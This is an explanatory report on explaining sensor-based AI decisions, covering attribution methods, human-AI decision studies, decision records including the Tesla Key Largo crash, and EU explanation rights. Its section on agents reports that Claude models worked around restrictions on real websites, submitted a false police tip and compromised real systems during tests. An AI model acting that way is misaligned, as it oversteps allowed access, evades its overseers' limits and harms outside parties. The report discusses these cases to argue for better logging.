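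For example, suppose a thermostat estimates the probability of "cooking" from temperature alone. The kitchen is at 24°C and the baseline is 18°C. In one model, the probability rises steadily from 0.1 at 18°C to 0.4 at 24°C and keeps rising. In another, it rises from 0.1 at 18°C to 0.6 at 21°C, then falls to 0.4 at 24°C and keeps falling. Temperature gets a score of 0.3 in both models, although a slightly warmer kitchen would make "cooking" more likely in the first and less likely in the second.

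The proof depends on the least favourable model, so networks trained on real data might be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this by training ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but not on images.

The theorem applies to features with more than a few possible values, such as thermostat readings and the acceleration readings from a watch, so it does not apply directly to a motion sensor that is only on or off.

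Two other papers report similar results. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can fail even on very simple functions if some features are correlated, but that scores for groups of features can succeed. This supports scoring the three kitchen motion sensors as a group. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that one score per sensor and moment can't represent a model in which the effect of a reading depends on earlier readings. In the flat, for example, an open cabinet might count towards "take medicine" only if the resident had just come into the kitchen. The paper proposes a stricter definition of faithfulness, but no method yet meets it.

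### Asking a narrower question

Bilodeau and colleagues do not conclude that explaining a model is hopeless. Their advice is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model enough times to find out. To learn whether a model responds to a feature, a tester can try random values of it near the current one. If the output never changes by more than L times the change in the feature, the chance of detecting a response after n runs is at least

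1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

where δ is the range of values tested and ε is the smallest change in output that matters. With L = 1, a range of 0.05 and a change of 0.01, each run has a 40% chance of detecting the response, and five runs have a 92% chance. The cost grows quickly when features can act together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for a chance of over 90%.

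Many of the caregiver's questions take less computation to answer. To find out whether the network would have logged a dose had the cabinet been open for two minutes, a program can change the cabinet's readings and run the network once more. The answer is exact, even if the altered morning is unusual, because she asked about that particular morning. But she has to think of the cabinet first, and feature scores may still help by suggesting what to ask.

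### Surveys and language models as judges

Surveys of which explanation people prefer avoid these technical problems, but the respondents can't see inside the network. Das and colleagues' "accuracy" measure had a similar limit because it was based only on whether an explanation mentioned a sensor near the activity.

Surveys are also slow and expensive. *Using Large Language Models to Compare Explainable Models* (Fiori, Civitarese and Bettini, 2024) therefore tests GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as replacements for the respondents. For each window of sensor data, the language model received the predicted activity and an explanation from each of three methods. It either picked the best explanation or rated each from 1 to 5, and the method with the most points won.

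They compared the results with the DeXAR study's two surveys, of 84 and 63 people, in which prototypes had come first, LIME second and Grad-CAM last. GPT-4 produced the same order, but three methods can be ordered in only six ways, so a random ranking would match one time in six. The scores could also be very close. In one test, GPT-3.5 scored prototypes just 1% higher than LIME.

Fiori and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only whether an explanation fits common sense about the activity. The judge had no access to the network, so it could not check what the network had used. If the network recognised cooking by the temperature near the bathroom, the judge would probably give a faithful explanation a low rating. It might also give a high rating to the sentence about a medicine bottle that no sensor had detected.

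## How explanations change understanding, trust and decisions

When a caregiver reads why a system reported a missed dose, she may understand the system better, trust it more, make a better decision about whether to phone, or notice that the report is wrong. Researchers often measure only one of these outcomes, but an explanation that improves one can leave another unchanged or make it worse.

Better decisions and better error-spotting are especially easy to confuse. If a decision has only two possible answers, such as whether the resident took her pills, then

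accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × c

where a is the share of the system's labels that are right, r is the share of right labels that the person accepts, and c is the share of wrong labels that she rejects. If 80% of labels are right and the caregiver accepts 85% of those and rejects half of the wrong ones, her accuracy is 78%. An explanation that just makes her more inclined to agree might raise r to 92.5% and lower c to 20%. Her accuracy would still be 78%, but she would now miss four out of five of the system's errors.

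### Six weeks with a screen on the door

People can use a system for weeks without learning how it works. In *How it Works*, Tullio, Dey and colleagues (2007) put screens outside the offices of four managers in a university's human resources department. Software on each manager's computer used signals such as typing, open windows and sound to estimate whether the manager was free, and the screen showed the result on a scale from red to green. One group of staff saw only the colour, while the other also saw up to three signals that had contributed most to it, such as "talking detected".

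The researchers interviewed eight staff members before the screens went up and four more times over the six weeks. Participants gradually dropped wrong guesses about what the system sensed, but they named no more of the real signals at the end than at the start (an average of 2.0 at the end and 2.1 at the start). Those who saw the signals on the screen did no better than those who didn't. When participants learned of a new signal one week, they had almost always stopped mentioning it by the next, unless the signal was talking.

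Their theories of how the system combined the signals hardly changed either. One participant believed throughout that the manager set the colour by remote control. This person saw the signals every day and took them as a justification for the manager's choice.

With only eight participants, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Still, the remote-control theory shows that people can fit an accurate explanation into a wrong idea of the system. Tullio and colleagues suspect that the information was too low-level, because it listed inputs without explaining how the system learned to use them. A caregiver who reads "cabinet, kitchen, hall" under every label could also fail to realise that the label is a statistical guess.

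"Why" explanations improved understanding and trust in the 2009 experiments by Lim, Dey and Avrahami. However, unlike the office staff, who had work to do, those participants only had to take a test.

### Trust when the system is uncertain

Explanations can also lower people's opinion of a system that is working well. In 2011 Lim and Dey ran a large controlled study with two applications, one responding to location and the other to sound. They varied how certain each application was and whether it behaved appropriately. Explanations improved people's impressions when certainty was high, but worsened them when an application behaved appropriately while displaying low certainty.

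Lim and Dey regard this as harm, which makes sense if people then abandon a useful application. But the lower opinion may not have been a mistake. Even when the system in the flat correctly reports a dose, a certainty of 55% means that almost half of its reports at that level will be wrong, provided its certainty scores are accurate. A caregiver who trusts the system less after seeing that figure has learned something true, but a vendor has a commercial reason to hide the figure.

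More explanation doesn't always change trust. *Engaging with AI* (2025) studied text and visual explanations in high-stakes decisions. With both types, people's ratings of the AI's accuracy rose only slightly, by an amount that could easily be due to chance, and individual ratings varied widely.

### Whether a person and a model do better together

For a decision aid, trust matters less than whether the person decides better. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that in earlier studies that had credited explanations with better decisions, the model alone did better than people with its help. For example, in one study of predicting dangerously low blood oxygen, on a measure where 1 is perfect, people scored 0.66 alone and 0.78 with the model's help, but the model alone scored 0.81.

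They therefore chose tasks that people and the model did about equally well, so that each could correct the other. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. After screening, each condition had about 100 participants, who earned bonuses for accuracy. Some saw the model's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was usually a set of words picked out by LIME.

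| Beer reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| Model alone | 84% |
| People with the model's answer and confidence | 89% |
| The same, with an explanation of the answer | 88% |

People working with the model did better than either alone on all three tasks, but adding explanations did not significantly improve results over showing the model's confidence. Explanations written by a person rather than generated by LIME also did not make judgements of reviews significantly more accurate.

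For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, a difference hidden in the average. For book reviews, however, the explanation improved accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. People easily recognised most of the model's mistakes on these reviews, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on it less. They could learn this because they saw after every answer whether they had been right. A caregiver rarely gets such feedback on a wrong "take medicine" label, since no alert goes out.

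Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the model's second choice whenever its confidence was low. Participants then agreed with uncertain answers less often, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Doubting an answer helps only if the person can find a better one. Among participants who judged beer reviews, 70% of those given a version of these explanations written by a person called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the model's confidence. A survey would therefore have made the explanations look successful.

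Explanations also made people more likely to abandon a correct decision for wrong advice in the loan experiment by He and colleagues.

### Making people decide first, or wait

People might catch more errors if they had to think before accepting an AI system's answer. Medicine and aviation have long used checklists and pauses for this purpose, and researchers call such devices cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three cognitive forcing functions with 199 people online.

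Participants saw photographs of meals and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then replace it with something similar in flavour but low in carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient for 75% of meals. It also suggested replacements and explained them by the carbohydrate saved and the similarity in flavour. Some people saw all this immediately, while others saw it only after clicking a button, making their own choice, or waiting 30 seconds.

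| Share of participants' choices that identified the right ingredient | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

On meals where the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of correct choices, though people with no AI still did much better. Across all meals, forcing made no significant difference. The experiment can't isolate the effect of the explanations, because everyone who got advice also got an explanation. Part of the fall from 49% to 8% might have happened with the advice alone.

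People tended to do worst on the AI's errors when using the designs they liked and trusted most. Cognitive forcing also helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than it helped others. On meals where the AI was wrong, it raised the share of this group who got both the ingredient and its replacement right from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which applies the idea to writing with AI, warns that too much friction can overload people and reduce their performance.

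Someone looking at a photograph of a meal can form an opinion without the AI, but the caregiver lives in another town. If she had to guess, before seeing the AI's label, whether her mother had taken her pills, she could rely only on her mother's usual habits. Forcing her to think first would help more if she could also see the sensor log or had spoken to her mother that morning.

### What the pooled experiments show

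Single experiments depend heavily on the task, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. To compare different tasks, they used a standardised difference called Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average score of the combination − average score of the better one alone) / standard deviation

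with a small correction for small samples. The overall result was −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. On average, then, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. They did much better than people without AI, with a g of 0.64.

| | Number of results | Against the better of human or AI | Against the human alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an explanation | 142 | −0.25 | 0.62 |
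| Without an explanation | 228 | −0.21 | 0.65 |

Explanations made no significant difference to either comparison, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should give them less attention. That may go too far, because the table compares different experiments and treats every kind of explanation as the same. An explanation that helps when the model is right and misleads when it is wrong could also have an average effect near zero, as in the beer reviews.

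Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. When the AI was better alone, adding a person lowered performance (g = −0.54). When the person was better, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46). One set of experiments used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In identifying birds, people were 81% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues think people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to ignore the AI.

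They have since automated the review with AI agents, which searched for papers, read them and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI (*AutoAnalysis*, 2026). People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35, from the 171 results that allowed this comparison).

This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding as exploratory, because experiments with explanations may also differ from those without them in other ways. The finding also doesn't show that people caught more errors. If a model is more accurate than its users, anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their scores.

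The type of explanation may also matter. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues on predicting people's incomes. Showing similar examples improved accuracy when the AI was right, while listing influential features tended to increase over-reliance when it was wrong. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that designers should match the form of support to the task instead of looking for one that always works.

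### Why people accept wrong answers with reasons attached

One proposed mechanism is that people treat an explanation as a sign of competence. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people form a general impression of how good the AI is and rarely evaluate each explanation on its content, and that the mere presence of reasons improves this impression. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) gives an example from neuroradiology, in which GPT-4's detailed, fluent rationales led people to defer to its recommendations even when they were wrong.

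The other mechanism is effort. *A Study of Deployed, Low-Cost Intelligent Interactive Systems* interviewed 21 people about everyday software that adapts to its users, and they generally expected reading an explanation to take more effort than it was worth. In a two-week diary study, 14 people wanted an explanation only 7% of the time. Skipping explanations seems sensible when the stakes are low.

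Buçinca and colleagues' study of meals suggests that people sometimes ignore even useful evidence. When the simulated AI made a mistake, it had failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. The explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised, so anyone who compared the list with the photograph could have spotted the missing one, but apparently few did.

Either mechanism could produce this result, but they call for different remedies. If people take reasons as a sign of competence, shorter or plainer explanations might lead them to accept fewer wrong answers. If people are avoiding the effort of checking, explanations need to make checking easier. A researcher could distinguish between the two by giving some participants meaningless reasons. If these raised acceptance of wrong answers as much as real reasons did, the content of the reasons is unlikely to be the cause.

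### When checking is cheaper than redoing the task

An explanation is most likely to help people catch errors when checking it takes less effort than doing the task themselves. In a hypothetical case, one in ten of the caregiver's labels is wrong, and she loses 30 minutes whenever she acts on a wrong one. Phoning her mother takes five minutes and always establishes whether the label is correct. Reading the explanation reveals 80% of the errors and never makes her doubt a correct label, and she phones whenever it reveals an error.

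| What the caregiver does | Average cost per label |
|---|---|
| Accepts every label | 0.1 × 30 = 3 minutes |
| Phones every time | 5 minutes |
| Reads an explanation that takes one minute to check | 1 + 0.08 × 5 + 0.02 × 30 = 2 minutes |
| Reads an explanation that takes three minutes to check | 3 + 0.08 × 5 + 0.02 × 30 = 4 minutes |

The one-minute explanation is worth reading, but the three-minute one loses more time on average than accepting every label, so it would be reasonable to skip it even though it reveals just as many errors. If a wrong label is ten times as harmful, the average loss is equivalent to 30 minutes for accepting every label, 7.4 for reading the one-minute explanation, and still five for phoning every time. When a missed dose is dangerous, the caregiver should phone her mother rather than rely on an explanation that misses one error in five.

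Many explanations do little to make a model's output easier to check. Highlighted words in a beer review show what influenced the model, but someone who wants to know whether the review is positive still has to read the rest. A caregiver can't learn from a list of influential sensors whether her mother took the pills. A message such as "The cabinet sensor has sent no data since Tuesday" is more useful because it shows her that she can't use the log to find out.

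Microsoft's *appropriate reliance* guidance describes how a model may answer a question from too little context, leaving users unable to judge the answer. Supplying the missing background might reduce over-reliance by giving people something to check the answer against.

People can also use what they know to correct the model before it answers. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which physical therapists reviewed an analysis of each patient and gave the AI feedback on particular features, which it then used to assess the patient. Therapists alone were 75% accurate and the AI alone 87%, but the AI with the therapists' feedback was 93% accurate. The therapists and the AI each did the part they were suited to, and nobody had to decide whether to believe a finished answer. The equivalent in the flat would be letting the caregiver tell the system that her mother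 now keeps her pills on the kitchen table.

### Trust in an unfavourable court decision

A person affected by a decision usually has to choose whether to challenge it. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had decided against them with the help of AI. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release, one group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation.

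On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among those who learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation, so both groups still leaned towards appealing.

The researchers attribute the effect mainly to a feeling of fair treatment. Respect was the strongest factor, accounting for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, says an explanation signals that the court respects people's need to understand the decision. Reading an explanation as a sign of respect has a similar weakness to reading it as a sign of competence, because a considerate explanation might convey respect whether or not it is faithful to what the AI computed.

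Real litigants also have lawyers, costs and far more at stake than people imagining a case. Fewer appeals are an improvement only if the abandoned ones would have failed. The study measured trust and intentions, not whether people could tell a sound decision from a mistaken one. If a council explained to the resident's family why it had concluded from sensor data that she could no longer live alone, they might feel respected and not object, even if the data showed missed doses only because of a flat battery.

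## Records for reconstructing what a system did

If the family did object, someone would have to find out whether the cabinet sensor was working on the mornings in question. Months later, no explanation method can establish that unless somebody kept the sensor's readings and battery history. LIME and SHAP also need the original input and model.

### What to keep

Seven kinds of record are needed to replay a decision and follow what came of it.

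| What to store | Example from the flat | What nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor input, with signs that the sensor works | Cabinet open for 20 seconds at 8:12, battery at 4% | Did the cabinet stay shut, or was the sensor dead? |
| Model version | The network installed on 3 March | Did an update cause the error? |
| Settings | Doses count only from six to nine | Did the model miss the dose, or did the rule exclude it? |
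| Output | "Cooking" 0.55, "take medicine" 0.41 | Was it a close call, or did the model find no sign of a dose? |
| Action | Message sent at 10:00, delivered at 10:40 | Did the caregiver respond late, or did the message arrive late? |
| Human interventions | A carer unplugged the hub at 7:50 | Did the system fail, or did somebody switch it off? |
| Synchronised clocks | Sensor, hub and phone agree to the second | Which event came first? |

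The software should store the sensor input both as it arrived and as the model received it. Investigators need the model's input for an exact replay, but they can detect a dead sensor only from the original data.

Clock errors are harder to notice than missing data. Suppose the hub's clock runs six minutes fast. The resident opens the cabinet at 8:56, the hub records 9:02, and the rule sends an alert because it counts doses only until nine. The log is complete and consistent, so anyone who reads it will conclude that she took her pills late.

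If a language model controls the home, its input also includes its instructions and everything its tools returned. The same input may produce different outputs, and a commercial supplier may withdraw the version that made the decision. An investigator may then be unable to replay the decision and have only the stored text and commands.

### What existing schemes require

For decades, cars have had event data recorders, which save a few seconds of data around a crash, including the car's speed, the use of the brake and accelerator, and whether the occupants wore seat belts. These data do not show what the car's cameras recognised.

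UN Regulation 157 covers cars that can keep their lane on a motorway without the driver's constant attention. It requires these cars to keep a separate record of events, such as the system switching on or off, asking the driver to take over, starting an emergency manoeuvre or detecting a collision. Each entry has a date and time, and the software version must be identifiable. Entries for some events, including requests to take over, also give a reason. The record is enough to establish whether the person or the system was driving, but not why the system overlooked an obstacle, because the regulation does not require it to include camera images or lists of detected objects.

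In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Winfield and Jirotka made the broader proposal that every robot and autonomous system should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which would continuously save sensor data and relevant information about the system's internal state. In the flat, these records would include the probabilities behind each label. They would cover most of the table above, but the proposal is not binding.

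The EU's AI Act does bind companies, but it is less specific. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help to identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and oversee its operation. The article sets minimum contents only for logs of remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. These logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Providers of other systems must work out which events are relevant, and could easily decide that battery levels are irrelevant.

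Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both duties cover only logs the organisation controls, and other laws, especially data protection law, can change the period.

These rules do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The trade body Leaseurope gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk systems embedded in products. English councils are outside the Act. An EU council's system would probably count as high-risk if the council used it to decide who is eligible for care, but a simple medicine reminder might not.

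### The Key Largo crash

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. McGee had pressed the accelerator and taken the car to 62 miles an hour. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

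After a crash, a Tesla's computer normally packs its data into a compressed file called a snapshot and sends it to the company. Tesla can use the snapshot to make a video of what the car detected and planned. *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) describes how staff find a snapshot by searching an index for the identification number of the car's Autopilot computer or of the trip.

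The journalists Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the car sent its snapshot almost immediately, Tesla's servers confirmed receipt, and the car marked its own copy for deletion. About two months later, a police investigator took the car's two control units to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted. The technician later stated that he had never switched on the unit containing the snapshot. Tesla withdrew this testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it.

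Angulo and the Benavides family sued, and from May 2023 their lawyers asked Tesla for the data. Tesla searched its index, found neither number and concluded that the car had never sent a snapshot. In 2024 the lawyers got the units back from the Florida Highway Patrol. Tesla proposed turning on the Autopilot unit to see what it held, but that could have started automatic updates and overwritten the file. The lawyers' consultant, a hacker known as greentheonly, worked from a copy instead. Within minutes he found data marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

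Tesla then admitted that the snapshot had been on its servers from the start. In April 2025 Judge Beth Bloom ruled that Tesla had been negligent and ordered it to pay the costs of recovering and testing the data, but she did not find enough evidence that it had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy anything. Thadani and Siddiqui cite testimony from an engineer on the Autopilot team that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the central copy. Tesla maintains that the relevant data was never deleted.

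### What the crash records established

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts both sides agreed on before the trial. McGee's car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Tahoe, but it gave no audible warning and did not brake. Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert about 1.65 seconds before the impact. In the three months McGee had owned the car, it had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving, and Tesla had not significantly restricted his use of Autopilot.

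Explaining the model's predictions would not have established any of this. A heat map might show which pixels led the car to recognise the pedestrian, but the lawsuit was about what the car did after recognising her, what alerts it gave the driver, and what Tesla knew about his habits. Answering those questions requires records of the car's actions, its alerts and the driver's earlier trips.

The records also supported both sides' arguments. In the video shown to the jury, the car detected the Tahoe from about 170 feet and a pedestrian from about 116 feet. At 62 miles an hour, those distances are 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact, respectively. The plaintiffs argued that the car should have warned McGee. Tesla argued that he would have had plenty of time to react if he had been watching, and McGee agreed that the junction was visible from at least 1,000 feet away, or 11 seconds at that speed.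 The plaintiffs' expert did not say conclusively that the emergency brake should have triggered.

Exact times also make general claims easier to check. Tesla (2025) argued after the trial that the car had warned McGee repeatedly, with one audible alert and four visual ones in the last 75 seconds. In the court's account, a visual alert 66 seconds before the impact warned that cruise control would not brake, and no other alert followed until Autopilot shut off. Both accounts can be true if most of the warnings came in the first nine seconds, which would have left McGee without one for more than a minute.

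The car recorded that Autopilot had shut off but not why, and the two sides still disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the automatic emergency brake. A record of each function's status, with a reason for every change, might have settled both questions. Regulation 157 requires some of this information, but Autopilot was outside its scope because it was a driver-assistance system.

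In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla owed about $43 million of the $129 million in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages. It asked for a new trial, partly because the jury had heard so much about the missing data, which Tesla called irrelevant to whether the car was defective. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supported" it (Carrier Management, 2026).

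Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. On 9 July 2026, Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla, asking the court to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed its own brief the same day and lists the case as pending.

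### A false tip to the police

Software agents leave no physical evidence for an investigator to examine, and the people they affect may not know that an agent was involved. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on actions its model Claude had taken on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

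In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the site marked it as spam. Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic could trace the tip to a particular model after two months, so some record must have survived. The delay was in finding the relevant entry, which is difficult at this scale. When Anthropic investigated separate incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests, it reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A simple automatic check, such as flagging every form an agent submits to an outside website, could leave reviewers with far less to read.

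Axios reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the environment for the security tests connected to the internet. A transcript of the model's actions might not reveal this cause, so an investigator would need the two organisations' messages and network settings as well as the model's output.

### When several organisations hold the evidence

Tesla's staff failed to find the file even though the company built the car, wrote its software and ran the servers. In the flat, the evidence may be spread across four organisations. The sensor maker has the records of battery readings and lost connections. The model supplier has the network's versions and probabilities. The integrator, which combined the parts into a product, has the medicine rule and the record of messages. The council has the records of maintenance visits and the notes of who responded.

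The family will probably ask the council for an explanation, and the council may have only the final labels. It can ask the other three, but the sensor maker may have deleted its data after 30 days, and the model supplier may identify the home by a number the council has never seen. Replacing the hub could change that number during the period in dispute. The AI Act would not fully solve this, because a deployer only has to keep the logs it controls, and a council that buys a finished service may control very few.

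The council has the most power to change this before it signs a contract. It could require all four organisations to use the same incident number, synchronise their clocks, keep records for the same period and hand over a readable copy on request. It could also ask for receipts like the confirmation stored in the car in the Tesla case, which was strong evidence because it was outside the company's servers. Such evidence may become harder to get without the manufacturer's help. According to greentheonly, who spoke to Thadani and Siddiqui, Tesla has since tightened access and he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

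These records would help establish which organisation made the mistake, though deciding who is responsible for it takes more than a log.

### The cost to privacy

Text logs from motion and door sensors take up little space, so a vendor could keep years of them cheaply. But the longer it keeps them, the more of the resident's life others can inspect. With a year of logs, the relative in the English study who timed carers in the kitchen could do the same for every visit in that year.

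Cars limit this by overwriting old data unless a crash triggers a permanent copy. The flat could similarly keep only the data from the hours around each alert. However, it would then lose the data behind false "take medicine" labels, which might go unnoticed until a pharmacist counts the leftover pills weeks later.

It would be better to keep different records for different periods. Model versions, settings, clock corrections and battery levels reveal very little about the resident, so the organisations could keep them for years. These records would be enough to show that the cabinet sensor was dead in March. Room-by-room readings reveal much more, so the organisations could delete them after a few months unless someone files a complaint.

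Any fixed retention period will be too short for some disputes. The Benavides family sued almost two years after the crash. A log kept for only the AI Act's six-month minimum would have been deleted about 18 months earlier. The vendor could keep older readings encrypted, with a key that only the resident holds. She would then control who sees them, but a resident with dementia might lose the key or be unable to give meaningful consent, and if she died, investigators would need another way to open the file.

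## Legal rights to an explanation

Records are of little use to the family unless the law requires someone to explain what they show. In the EU, the main obligation comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Its right to an explanation covers only decisions that seriously affect someone and involve no real human judgement. The system in the flat rarely makes such decisions.

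### What the GDPR requires

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects or "similarly significantly affects" them. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, the person can insist on human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The conditions are stricter for health data, where the organisation needs explicit consent or grounds of substantial public interest (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*).

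Organisations can't avoid Article 22 by having someone approve every output without reading it. Guidance from the EU's data protection authorities requires human involvement to be more than a token review.

Article 15 of the GDPR, the right of access, lets anyone ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. If the organisation makes decisions of the kind Article 22 covers, Article 15(1)(h) also requires it to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, part of the regulation's non-binding introduction, so lawyers argued for years about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation.

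### When a score counts as a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first had to settle who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. A lender had turned somebody down after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored them. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions.

In December 2023 the court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, according to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. Otherwise, only the lender would owe an explanation, and it would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

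Councils that buy care technology have the same problem. If an EU council ended a resident's home care because a supplier's software had scored her as unsafe to live alone, the supplier might owe her an explanation under the SCHUFA ruling. But SCHUFA decided what to calculate and why, which made it a "controller" under the GDPR. A supplier that handles data only on the council's instructions is a "processor", and the right of access applies to controllers. The resident would then have to ask the council, which may know very little about the model.

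### A phone contract for €10 a month

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is the leading case on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, which is hard to reconcile with the refusal.

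An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this was not enough. The ruling became final, but Dun & Bradstreet sent CK nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the company had already complied. CK sued again. The second court asked an expert what the company should disclose, and the expert listed:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
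- the mathematical formula;
- the value it had given her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data get the same value; and
- scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

That court then asked the CJEU what the GDPR requires. In February 2025 the CJEU held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation", because they can't effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. An organisation must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. An organisation can't use its model's complexity as a reason to refuse an explanation.

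The words "actually applied" amount to a legal requirement that explanations be faithful. A plausible explanation based on equal weighting does not meet this requirement if the company calculated the score another way, and the court held that Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain any difference between the two results. But the explanation must also be short enough for a lay person to follow. For a neural network with 990 inputs, a faithful explanation may not be short, and the court gave no method for testing whether a short one is faithful. CK became suspicious only because the score she received contradicted the refusal.

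The court suggested that, for profiling like CK's, a national court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation of the kind that Wachter and colleagues proposed with the GDPR in mind. It would give CK something to act on, but it might not reveal everything that had counted against her. The court left the choice to the national judge, so a company that supplies only counterfactuals risks having them found insufficient.

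Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a company making this claim must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake therefore conflicted with the GDPR. This compromise is sensible because a judge can appoint an expert to examine a formula that would mean nothing to CK, but she must bring a case to benefit from it, and hers took more than five years from the first ruling to the CJEU's answer. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the judgment in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

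### Newer rights in the EU

Three newer EU laws drop the word "solely", so they also cover decisions in which a person takes part.

| Law | What triggers the right | What the person can get | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data | May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision with such effects, based on the output of a listed high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Formally 2 August 2026 |
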